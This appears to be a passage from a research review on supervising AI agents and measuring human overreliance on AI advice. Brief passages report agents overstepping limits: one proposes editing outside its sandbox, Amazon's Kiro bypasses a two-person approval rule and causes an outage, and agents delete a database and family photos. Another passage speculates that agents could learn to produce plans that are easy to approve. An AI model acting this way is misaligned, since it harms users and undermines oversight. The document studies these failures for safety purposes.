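Users may not know what to expect from an agent even when a restriction is set outside the conversation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures of delegation, includes a first-person account of an agent that could change files only in a "sandbox" folder. When the user asked it to adjust a logging setting, it proposed editing a file outside that folder. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Amazon's Kiro agent took on the elevated access of the engineer who had assigned it a bug. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve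 changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. What the agent could do depended on whose access it had, and a person relying on the two-person rule might have had no reason to check that.

### What happened when people watched an agent

Products often rely on the user to catch an agent's mistakes by watching it work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on websites with dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched Operator do eight others. Every task contained one of 16 dark patterns, and the researchers didn't tell participants what the study was about.

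Watching was associated with better avoidance on ten patterns, the same on four, and worse on two. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14 of the 16, which matches its table only if the four ties count as improvements. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so small differences mean little.

A separate phase of the study had tested Operator with nobody watching. Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user at the other five. People watching it avoided those 11 patterns at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 100 percent when they worked alone. The results for the other five varied much more.

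| Dark pattern at which Operator had stopped to ask | Avoided alone | Avoided while watching |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Much of the improvement on the 11 patterns may therefore have come from Operator's choices rather than human oversight. The experiment cannot separate the two, because the people working alone had no agent. Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution, since participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping protected them even when they had not recognised the trick, but a cautious user of a real agent would also abandon some harmless tasks.

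Participants tended to look closely when the agent surprised them or asked for confirmation, and otherwise let it continue. Pilots monitor their mode displays in much the same way, looking when they expect a change. One participant said the agent had clicked on a product for them and "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66 percent of questionnaire answers after watching the agent, compared with 59 percent after working alone. The difference is small, and the agent may never have brought some of the dark patterns into view.

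Watching the agent also took effort. Its written plan and its actions appeared in separate panels, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. These are interview reports rather than measurements of workload. Participants watched recorded videos, which they could pause or skip, but they could not take over the task, so the study provides little evidence about how well people intervene once they notice a problem.

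### What the 2026 papers document

In their incident study, Wang and colleagues sort failures into 12 "failure modes", meaning kinds of failure, not states of a system. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases and kept incidents in which an agent failed while someone was using or encountering it. The person was involved in each of the agent's contributions in 453 incidents, and the agent worked by itself between points of involvement in 242. All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups.

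Several of the failures resemble problems from the cockpit. In 38 incidents, people could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. One user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had time to stop it, and 54 of these involved agents working by themselves. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

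Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a product is configured as well as on the model inside it. The incidents make this plausible but do not test it, because none involves the same model doing the same task in two configurations. The group with more autonomous agents is also mostly made up of later incidents, so differences between the groups may partly reflect newer technology. The counts come from reports by journalists and others, and the researchers do not use them to draw conclusions about how common each failure is.

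The records also cannot show how many incidents were mode confusions, because neither database records how autonomously the agent was running or whether it was supposed to stop for approval.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no experiment, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. They cite reports of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve, and a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Those developers used what the agent showed them during planning to predict what it would do when acting.

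Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop. If tired users approve plans without reading them, and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. The paper gives no example of a system in which this has happened.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. This is a good reason to think supervision is harder, but it does not show that supervisors deteriorate. Some of the evidence for deterioration comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a language model, and researchers would need to confirm it in people who supervise agents for months.

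### How far the cockpit comparison goes

An autopilot has a finite list of modes, even if pilots do not know all of them. Every earlier message in a conversation with a language model can affect its next response. Under the strict definition, each different conversation could therefore count as a separate mode, and no operator could learn them all.

Some of these unnamed states may matter for safety. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed records of coding agents and found that a statistical model predicted errors better when it accounted for earlier errors in the same session. The analysis is exploratory and its error labels are provisional, but an agent that has just misread a file may well be less reliable for a while, even if no setting has changed.

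AI products also often lack a proper mode display. The crew of flight 214 had the word HOLD in front of them in green, whereas a chatbot may give no sign that another model has taken over. Agents produce a lot of text about what they are doing, but Feng and colleagues warn that the reasoning an agent displays may not match the process that produced its action. Fluent text can therefore hide the system's state while appearing to explain it. Although a cockpit abbreviation is harder to understand, it comes from the system that controls the mode.

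Research on supervisory control mostly studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, as Wang and colleagues point out, while anyone can give an agent an open-ended task in ordinary language. Pilots with hundreds of hours on an aircraft still had gaps in their understanding of its modes, so there is little reason to expect untrained users to do better with a product whose settings change from month to month.

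These differences are a good reason not to call every change in an AI system's behaviour a mode change. If a chatbot is good at history and bad at chess, its user needs to learn the error boundary. A designer who treated this as mode confusion might add an indicator that gives the user no useful information.

The concept works much better for permissions and other explicit settings. Suppose that on Monday a user allows an agent to run one type of command without asking again. By Thursday the user has forgotten, and the agent uses that permission to delete something. As in Degani's cruise control example, the stored setting has no visible effect until a particular situation triggers it. The permission rules are finite even though the language model is not, so a search like Rushby's could look for every sequence after which the user expects the agent to ask but it acts without asking.

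Direct evidence of what users believe about the current mode is missing. Tang and colleagues measured whether people avoided deceptive designs, and Wang and colleagues classified reported failures, but neither study tested whether users knew which mode an agent was in. Sarter and Woods questioned pilots about the automation during quiet moments of a simulated flight. A researcher could do the same with a coding agent by pausing it at random and asking the user whether the agent will ask permission before running its next command.

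## How overreliance is defined and measured

Asking users what an agent will do next tests their beliefs, but overreliance is a behavior. To measure it, researchers usually give people a series of cases with known answers, along with a decision aid's advice on each, and count how often people follow the advice. Each case has one of four outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
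|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person follows. The underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the person rejects. Neither rate is very informative alone, since an operator who ignores the aid completely has an overreliance rate of zero.

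Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure both kinds of error. They take appropriate reliance to mean the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. They excluded studies that measured only people's accuracy, how often people agreed with the AI, or how often people switched to its answer. They found that researchers still do not agree on a standard set of measures.

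### Recording the person's own answer first

The four outcomes do not distinguish following advice from happening to agree with it. Suppose an aid wrongly labels a chest scan "normal" and the radiologist does the same. If she saw the label before deciding, the case counts as overreliance, although she might have made the same mistake without the aid.

A sequential design avoids this problem. The person answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. To measure overreliance, the researcher can look at cases where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong, and count how often the person gave up the right answer. The matching count for underreliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right. In a concurrent design, the advice appears with the case, so there is no earlier answer to compare with the final one. Of the experiments that Raees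 and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and four a concurrent one, with some using both.

The drawback of asking for a first answer is that it changes the task. People who have given one have already thought about the case and may not want to change their answer, so they may overrely less than in ordinary use, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Some designers ask for a first answer to reduce overreliance.

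Researchers can also withhold the advice on some cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an online experiment in which clinicians worked through four descriptions of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received an AI's advice on all but one case, chosen at random. The unaided cases show how often clinicians choose well by themselves. With enough participants, researchers can use this comparison to tell whether bad advice makes a group's decisions worse, but they cannot tell which clinician would have treated a given patient correctly without it.

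If the answer is a number, people can follow advice part of the way. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common measure for this, called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an aid's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero.

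A high weight can be appropriate. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average, although moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate. The weight measures how much people relied on the advice, but a researcher needs the true value to know whether they should have.

### When following wrong advice is the best policy

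Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 cases, and three operators use it differently.

| Operator | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Overreliance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Rejects selectively | 5 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 85 |
| Rejects half at random | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 71 |

The selective operator follows 75 right recommendations and solves the 15 rejected cases alone, getting 7 of the 10 where the aid was wrong and 3 of the 5 where it was right, for a total of 85 correct answers. The random operator follows only 40 right recommendations. Solving the rejected cases at the same rates adds 7 correct answers where the aid was wrong and 24 where it was right, for a total of 71.

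Both operators have an overreliance rate of 50 percent, but one does better than the person who follows every recommendation and the other does much worse. Rejecting a recommendation helps only if the person's own answer is more likely to be right than the aid's in that case. The random operator solves 31 of 50 rejected cases, or 62 percent, while the aid is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who cannot tell which advice is wrong should therefore follow all of it, including the 20 wrong recommendations. Training that only made this person more suspicious would lower the overreliance rate but lead to more wrong decisions.

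This is why it helps to compare people with a policy of always following the aid. The sepsis study did this in an exploratory analysis. It used unaided clinicians' decisions that matched each AI system's recommendations to simulate how good treatment would have been if everyone had followed that system.

The 100-case example assumes that all errors are equally serious. If accepting wrong advice is much worse than rejecting right advice, as in Bansal and colleagues' game, always following the advice may no longer be the best policy.

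### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

An operator can lose accuracy by following the aid too often, or by following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues proposed a way to separate these two losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the aid's recommendation, and compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

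Suppose that 30 of the 100 cases are blurred scans and 70 are clear. The aid is right on 68 of the clear scans but only 12 of the blurred ones, so it is right on 80 overall. A radiologist working alone is right on 60 percent of each kind. The best policy is to follow the aid on clear scans and reject it on blurred ones, which gives 68 + 18 = 86 correct decisions. The measure uses the score each radiologist could have reached by making the same number of rejections but choosing the best cases to reject.

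| Radiologist | Score | Best score with as many rejections | Lost by relying too much or too little | Lost by choosing the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 80 | 6 | 0 |
| Rejects the aid on 10 blurred scans | 82 | 82 | 4 | 0 |
| Rejects the aid on 30 scans at random | 74 | 86 | 0 | 12 |

The radiologist who rejects only 10 scans, all blurred, already knows where the aid is weak and needs to act on that knowledge more often. The one who rejects 30 at random needs to learn that blur matters, and telling this person to trust the aid less would not help. The ordinary overreliance rate does not distinguish the two. It is 70 percent on average for both, even though the first radiologist makes better decisions.

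The ideal decision-maker does not know which recommendations are wrong. Someone who knew could reject exactly those 20, solve 12 of them and score 92, but the scans don't show enough to identify all 20. If the screen also hid the blur, the best possible score would be 80, and the radiologist who followed every recommendation would have reached it.

This makes the measure fairer to the person than a plain count of errors, but the researcher also has to know how accurate people are on their own and which clues they can see. A researcher who overlooks a useful clue will set the ideal score too low and may conclude that people did as well as they could.

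### Why trust questionnaires give a different answer

Questionnaires are easier to run than behavioural measures, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected subjective ratings as well as measuring behaviour. Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers cannot tell from trust ratings whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

People's trust ratings may not match their reliance, partly because a trust questionnaire usually asks about the system as a whole, while reliance happens case by case. Someone may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, so its advice changes few of their decisions. Another person may distrust a system but use it because the job requires it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on AI to save time, reduce their workload or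 find out what it can do.

Trust and reliance can rise together without any improvement in the operator's judgement. If the operator who rejects half the advice at random comes to trust the aid completely, the number of correct decisions rises from 71 to 80 and the overreliance rate from 50 to 100 percent. The trust score would also rise, but it would not show that the operator still cannot tell good advice from bad.

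Confidence ratings are also hard to interpret. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI afterwards, but higher confidence while working with the AI went with more reliance on it. The researchers used the same five-point scale both times, so a high score could indicate either less or more reliance, depending on when they asked.

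### Four in five, or 7 percent

Two recent results seem to differ widely on how common overreliance is. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and let them decide whether to consult an AI assistant. When people consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer about four times out of five.

Rosbach and colleagues reported a rate of 7 percent among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from an AI system. The system was a real image-recognition program that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Half the images in each session had a time limit. An estimate counted as right if it was on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires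 at least that proportion of tumour cells.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the 7 percent figure from this experiment, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

Much of the difference may come from the denominators. Shaw and Nave's figure is a share of the occasions when people received wrong advice. The pathology figure is a share of all estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right. It covers cases in which an expert was right alone, but the AI was wrong and the expert's second estimate was wrong too. If every expert completed every image, there were 560 estimates made with the AI, and 7 percent of them is about 39.

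The overreliance rate for the operator who follows everything depends heavily on the method. Shaw and Nave's method gives 100 percent. Dividing by all cases gives at most 20 percent, because the aid is wrong in only 20 of the 100 cases. If the operator would have got 12 of those 20 right alone, the pathology method gives 12 percent.

The 7 percent could therefore come from experts who resisted most of the bad advice or from experts who accepted most of it. Suppose the expert had been right when working alone and the AI was wrong in 10 of every 100 estimates. Seven reversals would mean that experts gave in 70 percent of the time, close to Shaw and Nave's result. If there were 35 such estimates, the rate would be 20 percent.

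The experiments differ in other ways as well:

- Shaw and Nave's figure can include people who would have given the same wrong answer without the AI. The pathology figure leaves out everyone who was wrong at first.
- Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to ask for help, and they may have asked mostly about problems they could not solve. The pathologists received advice on every image in the second session.
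- The pathologists were doing a task from their own profession. Those with more experience relied less on the AI, so expertise may account for some of the gap.

The pathology figure has its own weaknesses. An expert who moved from 24 to 26 percent on an image with a true value of 20 would count as a case of overreliance, while one who moved from 60 to 90 would not, because both numbers are above the threshold. Some experts might also have crossed the threshold without any advice, because people do not give identical estimates two weeks apart. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

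These reversals were no more frequent under a time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, which a simple count of errors would not show. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it, despite the new errors. Similarly, an operator who followed every recommendation scored higher than the random operator but had twice the overreliance rate.

Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found that bad advice overturned correct judgements at rates of 6 to 11 percent. They also cite a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. The 26 percent is a relative increase, so it cannot be compared directly with the earlier rates. If clinicians made errors on 40 percent of cases without advice, a 26 percent increase would raise their error rate to about 50 percent.

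Most experiments also require an answer, so they cannot measure whether advice makes people less likely to admit not knowing. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. When the screen showed deliberately wrong AI suggestions, far fewer people admitted not knowing. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and confidence nearly doubled. Among people who follow wrong advice, the four-outcome table does not distinguish those who would otherwise have made their own mistake from those who would have said "I don't know". The difference matters outside an experiment, where a person who admits not knowing might ask someone else.

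### Decisions with no correct answer

All these measures require a correct answer, which much expert work does not have. For example, an analyst may have to choose between two reasonable statistical methods. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent can write the code and run the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

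Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 professionals who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. Each used the coding agent Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme for fictional farms had worked, and then recommended whether to expand it. The analysts had to make four methodological decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each of which had two defensible options.

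According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50 percent, because the coin would match an analyst's own preference half the time. Put another way, analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

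Some analysts had already expressed a preference before the agent made its case, which allows a before-and-after comparison like the one in a sequential design. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that these analysts switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6 percent when it agreed. In many cases, therefore, analysts abandoned a preference they had already expressed after the agent argued against it.

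The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. Mediafax reports that 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it and 36 percent when it did not. In the main statistical model, a difference this large could arise by chance about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid notes that an unadjusted analysis gave p = 0.037, and that both tests were one-sided.

The analysts' own accounts would have revealed little of this. Most remembered their decisions accurately, and just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

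No accuracy-based measure would count any of these decisions as overreliance. Such measures divide by the number of cases with wrong advice, and there were none here, so the rate is undefined rather than zero. Randomly assigning the agent's preference solves part of the problem, because it shows how much the agent influenced people without requiring a known right answer.

The result does not show that the experts were influenced too much. TecnoAndroid points out that accepting a sound argument for a reasonable method does not mean giving up one's own judgement. Following a colleague's advice when two options are equally good also does not reduce accuracy. The result is still troubling for anyone who counts on the expert as an independent check, because a coin flip determined most of the methodological choices. If thousands of analysts used an agent with the same preference, their studies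 would tend to agree for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

The effect may differ in size in ordinary use. The researchers had told the agent to advocate one side, whereas an agent without such instructions might present both options evenly or not consistently favor the same one. KIberblick reports that they also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Three of the 50 people with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 other analysts who chose to work without one. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison cannot show what the agent changed.

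Ibrahim and colleagues also define overreliance by how people reached a decision. When they classified reported AI incidents, they counted overreliance as relying on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. By that standard, an analyst choosing between two reasonable methods would be overrelying if they accepted the agent's suggestion unread, but not if they accepted it after trying both methods on the data. To apply the standard, a researcher would have to record how people checked the advice as well as what they chose, and decide in advance how much checking is enough.

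## Whether a wrong mental model explains overreliance

An overreliance rate shows how often people follow wrong advice, but not why. One explanation is divergence: people follow bad advice because they have a false picture of the process or of the aid. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. People's models of the process or the aid are wrong in places that a researcher can identify.
2. People use these models to decide when to rely on the aid.
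3. Correcting a model therefore corrects the reliance.
4. No other cause accounts for the same errors.

If all four are true, overreliance is a problem of knowledge, and better teaching or better displays should eliminate it. If the fourth is false, better teaching and displays will prevent only some errors.

The first premise has the most evidence. Most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study left out the same step when aborting a take-off, and the trivia players in Kelly and colleagues' study overrated an AI that was no better than a human player. Of the four gaps described earlier, the one between a person's model of the aid and the aid's behaviour matters most here, because people need that model to decide whether to accept a recommendation. But a person can hold a false belief about an aid for years without meeting a case where it matters. To support the conclusion, a study has to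 show that people accept wrong advice where their model is wrong.

### Learning where an aid fails

In 2019 Bansal and colleagues tested the second premise by varying how hard an aid's error boundary was to learn. The boundary could be simple or complex to describe, and the errors could be consistent or partly random. The experiments also varied the number of features that described each case. People learned simple, consistent boundaries more easily, and these properties also affected how well the person and the aid performed together.

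Habit or general trust does not easily explain this result. Someone who relied on an aid for either reason would perform equally well with any two equally accurate aids, however complicated their errors. The same group's game with the AI partner Marvin also supports the premise, since players did worse when an update changed which cases Marvin got wrong.

The players, though, could judge Marvin's answers only from their mental model of it, whereas a radiologist can also look at the scan. The game is therefore weaker evidence about people who can judge an answer for themselves.

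Random errors also limit how much a better mental model can help. Suppose an aid misreads about 40 percent of blurred scans, with no pattern to the errors, and a radiologist working alone misreads about half. Even if she knows both rates, without further clues she does best by following the aid on every blurred scan, including the ones it misreads.

The most relevant evidence for the third premise comes from telling people where an aid fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system, work out how it performs on subgroups of cases, and tell users what they find. According to *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), these descriptions help people recognise the AI's failures and rely on it more where it is more accurate. Such evidence is still scarce. *Navigating AI Errors*, a human factors paper published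 in July 2026, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

### Learning how an aid works

A company could also explain how its system works, in the hope that people will supervise it better. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing tools. Each wrote a cover letter for a customer service job in 15 to 20 minutes. Pressing the tab key brought up to five suggestions for continuing the text. The researchers had altered the software to insert a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions, chosen at random.

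Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions, how the tool filters them, and how the writer's text and instructions change them. The second group did better on a short quiz afterwards about how the tool works.

The better-informed group accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, flagged more mistakes per word in those letters (p < 0.05), a moderate difference of 0.67 standard deviations. Rismani and colleagues had expected the opposite on both measures. The flawed share of all accepted suggestions was also higher in this group, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.084). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited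 suggestions, or in how raters judged their letters' relevance, flow or tone.

This result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, with no correction for the number of tests. In a pilot with eight people, the difference ran in the opposite direction, with flawed suggestions making up 11 percent of those the better-informed participants accepted and 22 percent of those the others accepted. In the main study, 16 of the 24 people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the long one. Native language made no significant difference to how many flawed suggestions people accepted, but Grammarly's count also includes the writers' own mistakes.

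Even if the result holds up, it does not refute the third premise. The longer video explained how the tool works, not where it fails. No explanation of language models could have helped people predict which suggestions would be flawed, because the software chose them at random. The study does provide evidence against the looser belief that understanding a system makes people better at overseeing it. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the tool seem more competent. The better-informed group rated it as easier to use, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

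All the participants noticed mistakes in the suggestions, which is harder to reconcile with the divergence account. They knew the aid was unreliable and could find its errors by reading carefully, but some of the errors still seem to have stayed in the letters.

### Knowing that an aid fails and not checking

An older experiment casts more doubt on the second premise. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated aviation monitoring task and told them that the automated aid was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were 100 percent reliable. Anyone who believed this could settle every disagreement between the aid and the instruments by following the instruments, but many students followed the aid. A false model of the aid cannot explain their errors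 unless they forgot or disbelieved what they were told.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked more closely at what goes wrong at such moments. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a fault set off an alarm, and the aid then displayed a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. Participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each visible for 10 seconds. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

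In two earlier studies that used much the same task, 21 percent and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of these people had not opened all the readings they needed, and only a minority of those who checked everything made the error. The main problem was therefore that participants didn't check all the readings, rather than that they chose to believe the aid over contrary evidence.

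In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three. The simplest aid only diagnosed the fault, the next also listed what to do, and the most automated one also carried out the steps once the student confirmed them. The bias appeared with all three aids, although the researchers had expected people to be less careful with a more automated one. Other studies did find a difference between types of aid. In one that Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. They tended to follow the aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel the error from the aircraft's movements. Its errors hurt their performance more when it recommended an action than when it only described the ice.

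In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, which examined how the bias develops with experience, a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a record of good performance did. The researchers conclude that people may accept a wrong diagnosis because they do not check it fully, because they see contrary evidence and discount it, or because they look at the evidence without taking it in.

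Only some of this competes with the divergence account. Skipping a check is reasonable for someone who believes that the aid never fails. In the earlier studies, people who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to accept its diagnosis without checking. Seeing a failure presumably corrected the others' model of the aid and made them check more, as the third premise implies. Someone who opens the right reading but does not take it in has a different problem, because the evidence is on the screen and their beliefs about the aid may be accurate.

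### Complacency and the cost of checking

Overreliance is often called "complacency". Alberdi and colleagues argue that the word is too coarse. Using it puts the blame on operators without identifying what went wrong, and encourages designers to treat training as the remedy for errors that have several causes.

The main example Alberdi and colleagues use is software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. An expert clinician, called a reader, decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The marks are supposed to stop readers from overlooking something. Previous studies had concluded that the software was helpful or made no difference on average. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for others. They could not attribute the new errors to complacency, because the errors could occur even when readers said they mistrusted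 the software.

They describe several ways in which a reader using the software might miss a cancer:

- The reader searches the image less thoroughly.
- The reader has decided to recall the patient but reverses the decision because the software marked nothing, which the procedure forbids.
- The reader becomes less cautious about borderline features and waits for the software to mark them before recalling the patient.

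The last two depend on what the reader thinks a missing mark means, so a better model of the aid could prevent them. The first can happen without any false belief. Software that catches more cancers usually also marks more harmless spots. Readers spend time working out why each mark is there, so they have less time to search the rest of the image. They can then miss a cancer without following any bad advice, and training them to be more suspicious would not recover that time.

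Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people overrely when checking takes more effort than it seems worth. Wickens and Dixon, whom Alberdi and colleagues cite, had similarly argued that operators can know a diagnostic tool is unreliable and still depend on it to save attention for other work. Suppose that checking a diagnosis takes 30 seconds and the aid is wrong once in 50 times. An operator who checks everything spends 25 minutes for each error caught. Skipping the checks makes sense if a wrong repair wastes only 10 minutes, but not if it endangers a crew.

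The operator's model of the aid still affects this calculation. Someone who thinks the aid is wrong once in 500 times would expect to spend more than four hours checking for each error they catch, and might skip checks that were worth making. Researchers can pay people to be accurate, without changing the aid, to test how much of the overreliance comes from reluctance to make an effort.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

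Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the payment in this way in three of their five experiments. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details they expected to be largely missing from online text, and the language model they used was almost always wrong. In the paid conditions, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing.

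The first of these three experiments, with 812 people, also asked participants how confident they were in each answer.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| AI available, payment | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

People consulted the AI slightly less often when money was at stake, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. In the next experiment, every question came with a reminder of the payments. People with AI then declined to answer 8 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, but those without AI declined 41 percent of the time.

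In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Payment raised accuracy from 7 to 14 percent. People who had no AI scored 27 percent, so payment closed about a third of the gap. If people had accepted the advice only because thinking harder was not worth the effort, payment should have closed more of it. The test is not decisive, because 10 cents is very little money and more effort may not help someone who has forgotten the turtle's colour. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked the answer up elsewhere.

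Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But a lower threshold alone would not make people surer of their answers, and in this study their confidence more than doubled when no money was at stake.

In the paid conditions, answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50 percent. If people with the AI meant their average confidence rating of 73.5 as a probability, they expected to gain about 5 cents per answer, so answering made sense to them. But if the percentages in the table are shares of all six questions, they lost about 6 cents per question.

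A false belief about the AI fits these numbers at least as well as a lowered threshold. Participants may not have known that a model trained mainly on text is unreliable about what appears on a cinema screen. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trust the AI, find committing less risky when an answer is available, or lose the feeling of not knowing when they read fluent text. Warning half the participants in advance about the model's weakness would help decide between these explanations. If the warned participants declined to answer as often as people without AI, that would strongly support the third premise.

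The experiments show what happens when advice is almost always wrong, but most aids are more accurate than that. The researchers also tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often correct on the others. Someone using one of these models would have more reason to accept its answers and would find its error boundary harder to learn.

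### Misjudging oneself

Someone deciding whether to follow advice also needs to know how likely their own answer is to be right. A person with a perfect mental model of an aid can still give up a correct answer because they lack confidence in it. Overconfidence should instead lead people to reject good advice.

Ma and colleagues tested this idea in three studies. To measure how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, they grouped answers by stated confidence, took the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by group size. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in half their answers and gets 70 percent of those right, and is 60 percent confident in the other half and gets 60 percent of those right. The differences are 20 and 0 points, so the average is 10.

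In the first study, people predicted other people's incomes, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. They made more errors when their confidence did not match whether they were right. The second study involved no AI and compared three ways of correcting self-confidence. Asking people to consider the opposite of their answer worked, and so did giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. Considering the opposite was more demanding, and people liked it less.

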